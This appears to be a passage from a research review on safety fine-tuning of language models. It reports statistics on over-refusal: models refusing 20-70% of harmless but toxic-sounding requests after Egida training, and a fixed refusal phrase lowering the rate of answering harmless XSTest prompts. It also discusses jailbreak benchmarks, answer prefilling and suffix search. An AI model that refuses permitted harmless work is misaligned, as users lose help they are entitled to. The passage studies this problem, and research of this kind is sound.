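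Egida had a similar effect on some models. After training on close to 4,000 pairs, the 70B Llama model refused more than 20% of harmless requests that sounded toxic. In an extended experiment with 50,000 pairs, the 8B Llama model refused up to 35% of one set of such requests and 70% of a harder set. The 72B Qwen model's refusal rate stayed stable. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues advise against mixing harmless requests into this kind of training, whereas Qi and colleagues relied on them to preserve the model's behaviour.

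Recovery training looks cheaper, but AlpacaEval is a poor test of this particular cost, because few of its instructions sound dangerous.

The stock phrase that opens a refusal may be one cause of excessive refusal. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) split refusals into this phrase and the reasons that follow it, then trained base models on versions with and without the phrase. For each model, they used 1,024 general examples and 256 safety examples from the Safety-Tuned LLaMAs data. They also put the same kinds of refusal into an extended URIAL prompt with five examples, two of them added for safety.

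| Base model and method | Safety answers contain | Complied, AdvBench | Complied, MaliciousInstruct | Answered, harmless XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | Phrase and reasons | 2% | 2% | 39% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | Reasons only | 2% | 6% | 71% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, URIAL | Phrase and reasons | 4% | 3% | 52% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, URIAL | Reasons only | 6% | 6% | 81% |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned | Phrase and reasons | 1% | 0% | 49% |
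| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned | Reasons only | 4% | 6% | 75% |
| Mistral-7B, URIAL | Phrase and reasons | 0% | 4% | 49% |
| Mistral-7B, URIAL | Reasons only | 0% | 4% | 72% |

Dropping the fixed refusal phrase let the models answer far more harmless prompts, with at most a small rise in harmful compliance. The problem seems to be the repetition of one opening more than what the opening says. When Kim and Kim put the same friendly greeting before every explanation, the fine-tuned Llama model answered only 44% of the harmless prompts. It answered 55% when they used 15 different refusal phrases instead of one. A model probably learns easily to associate a fixed opening with alarming words in the request.

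The table also compares in-context alignment with small-data fine-tuning on the same base models and harmless requests. With reasons only, URIAL did better than fine-tuning for Llama and slightly worse for Mistral. 256 safety examples among 1,280 were enough for low harmfulness rates on plain requests, but LIMA's 13 among 1,000 were not.

Kim and Kim tested the fine-tuned models on four benchmarks that they describe as jailbreak-style. For Llama, the average rate of harmful answers was 20% after training on reasons only and 21% after training on both reasons and the phrase. For Mistral, the rates were 15% and 16%. Training on the phrase alone was worse, at 25% for Llama and 27% for Mistral. Removing the phrase therefore didn't make the models easier to jailbreak with ready-made prompts, but these rates are far above the 2% to 6% for plain requests.

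These benchmarks don't show how well the models would resist a prefilled answer or a suffix search. The models trained without the phrase were less certain of their first token on harmful requests, so their refusals depended less on one opening. Recovering from a harmful opening is a separate ability, and none of their training examples demonstrated it. Kim and Kim's 256 safety examples could be turned into recovery examples by putting part of a harmful answer before each explanation. Training the same base models on each version and then prefilling their answers would show whether so small a dataset can teach recovery without preference training.
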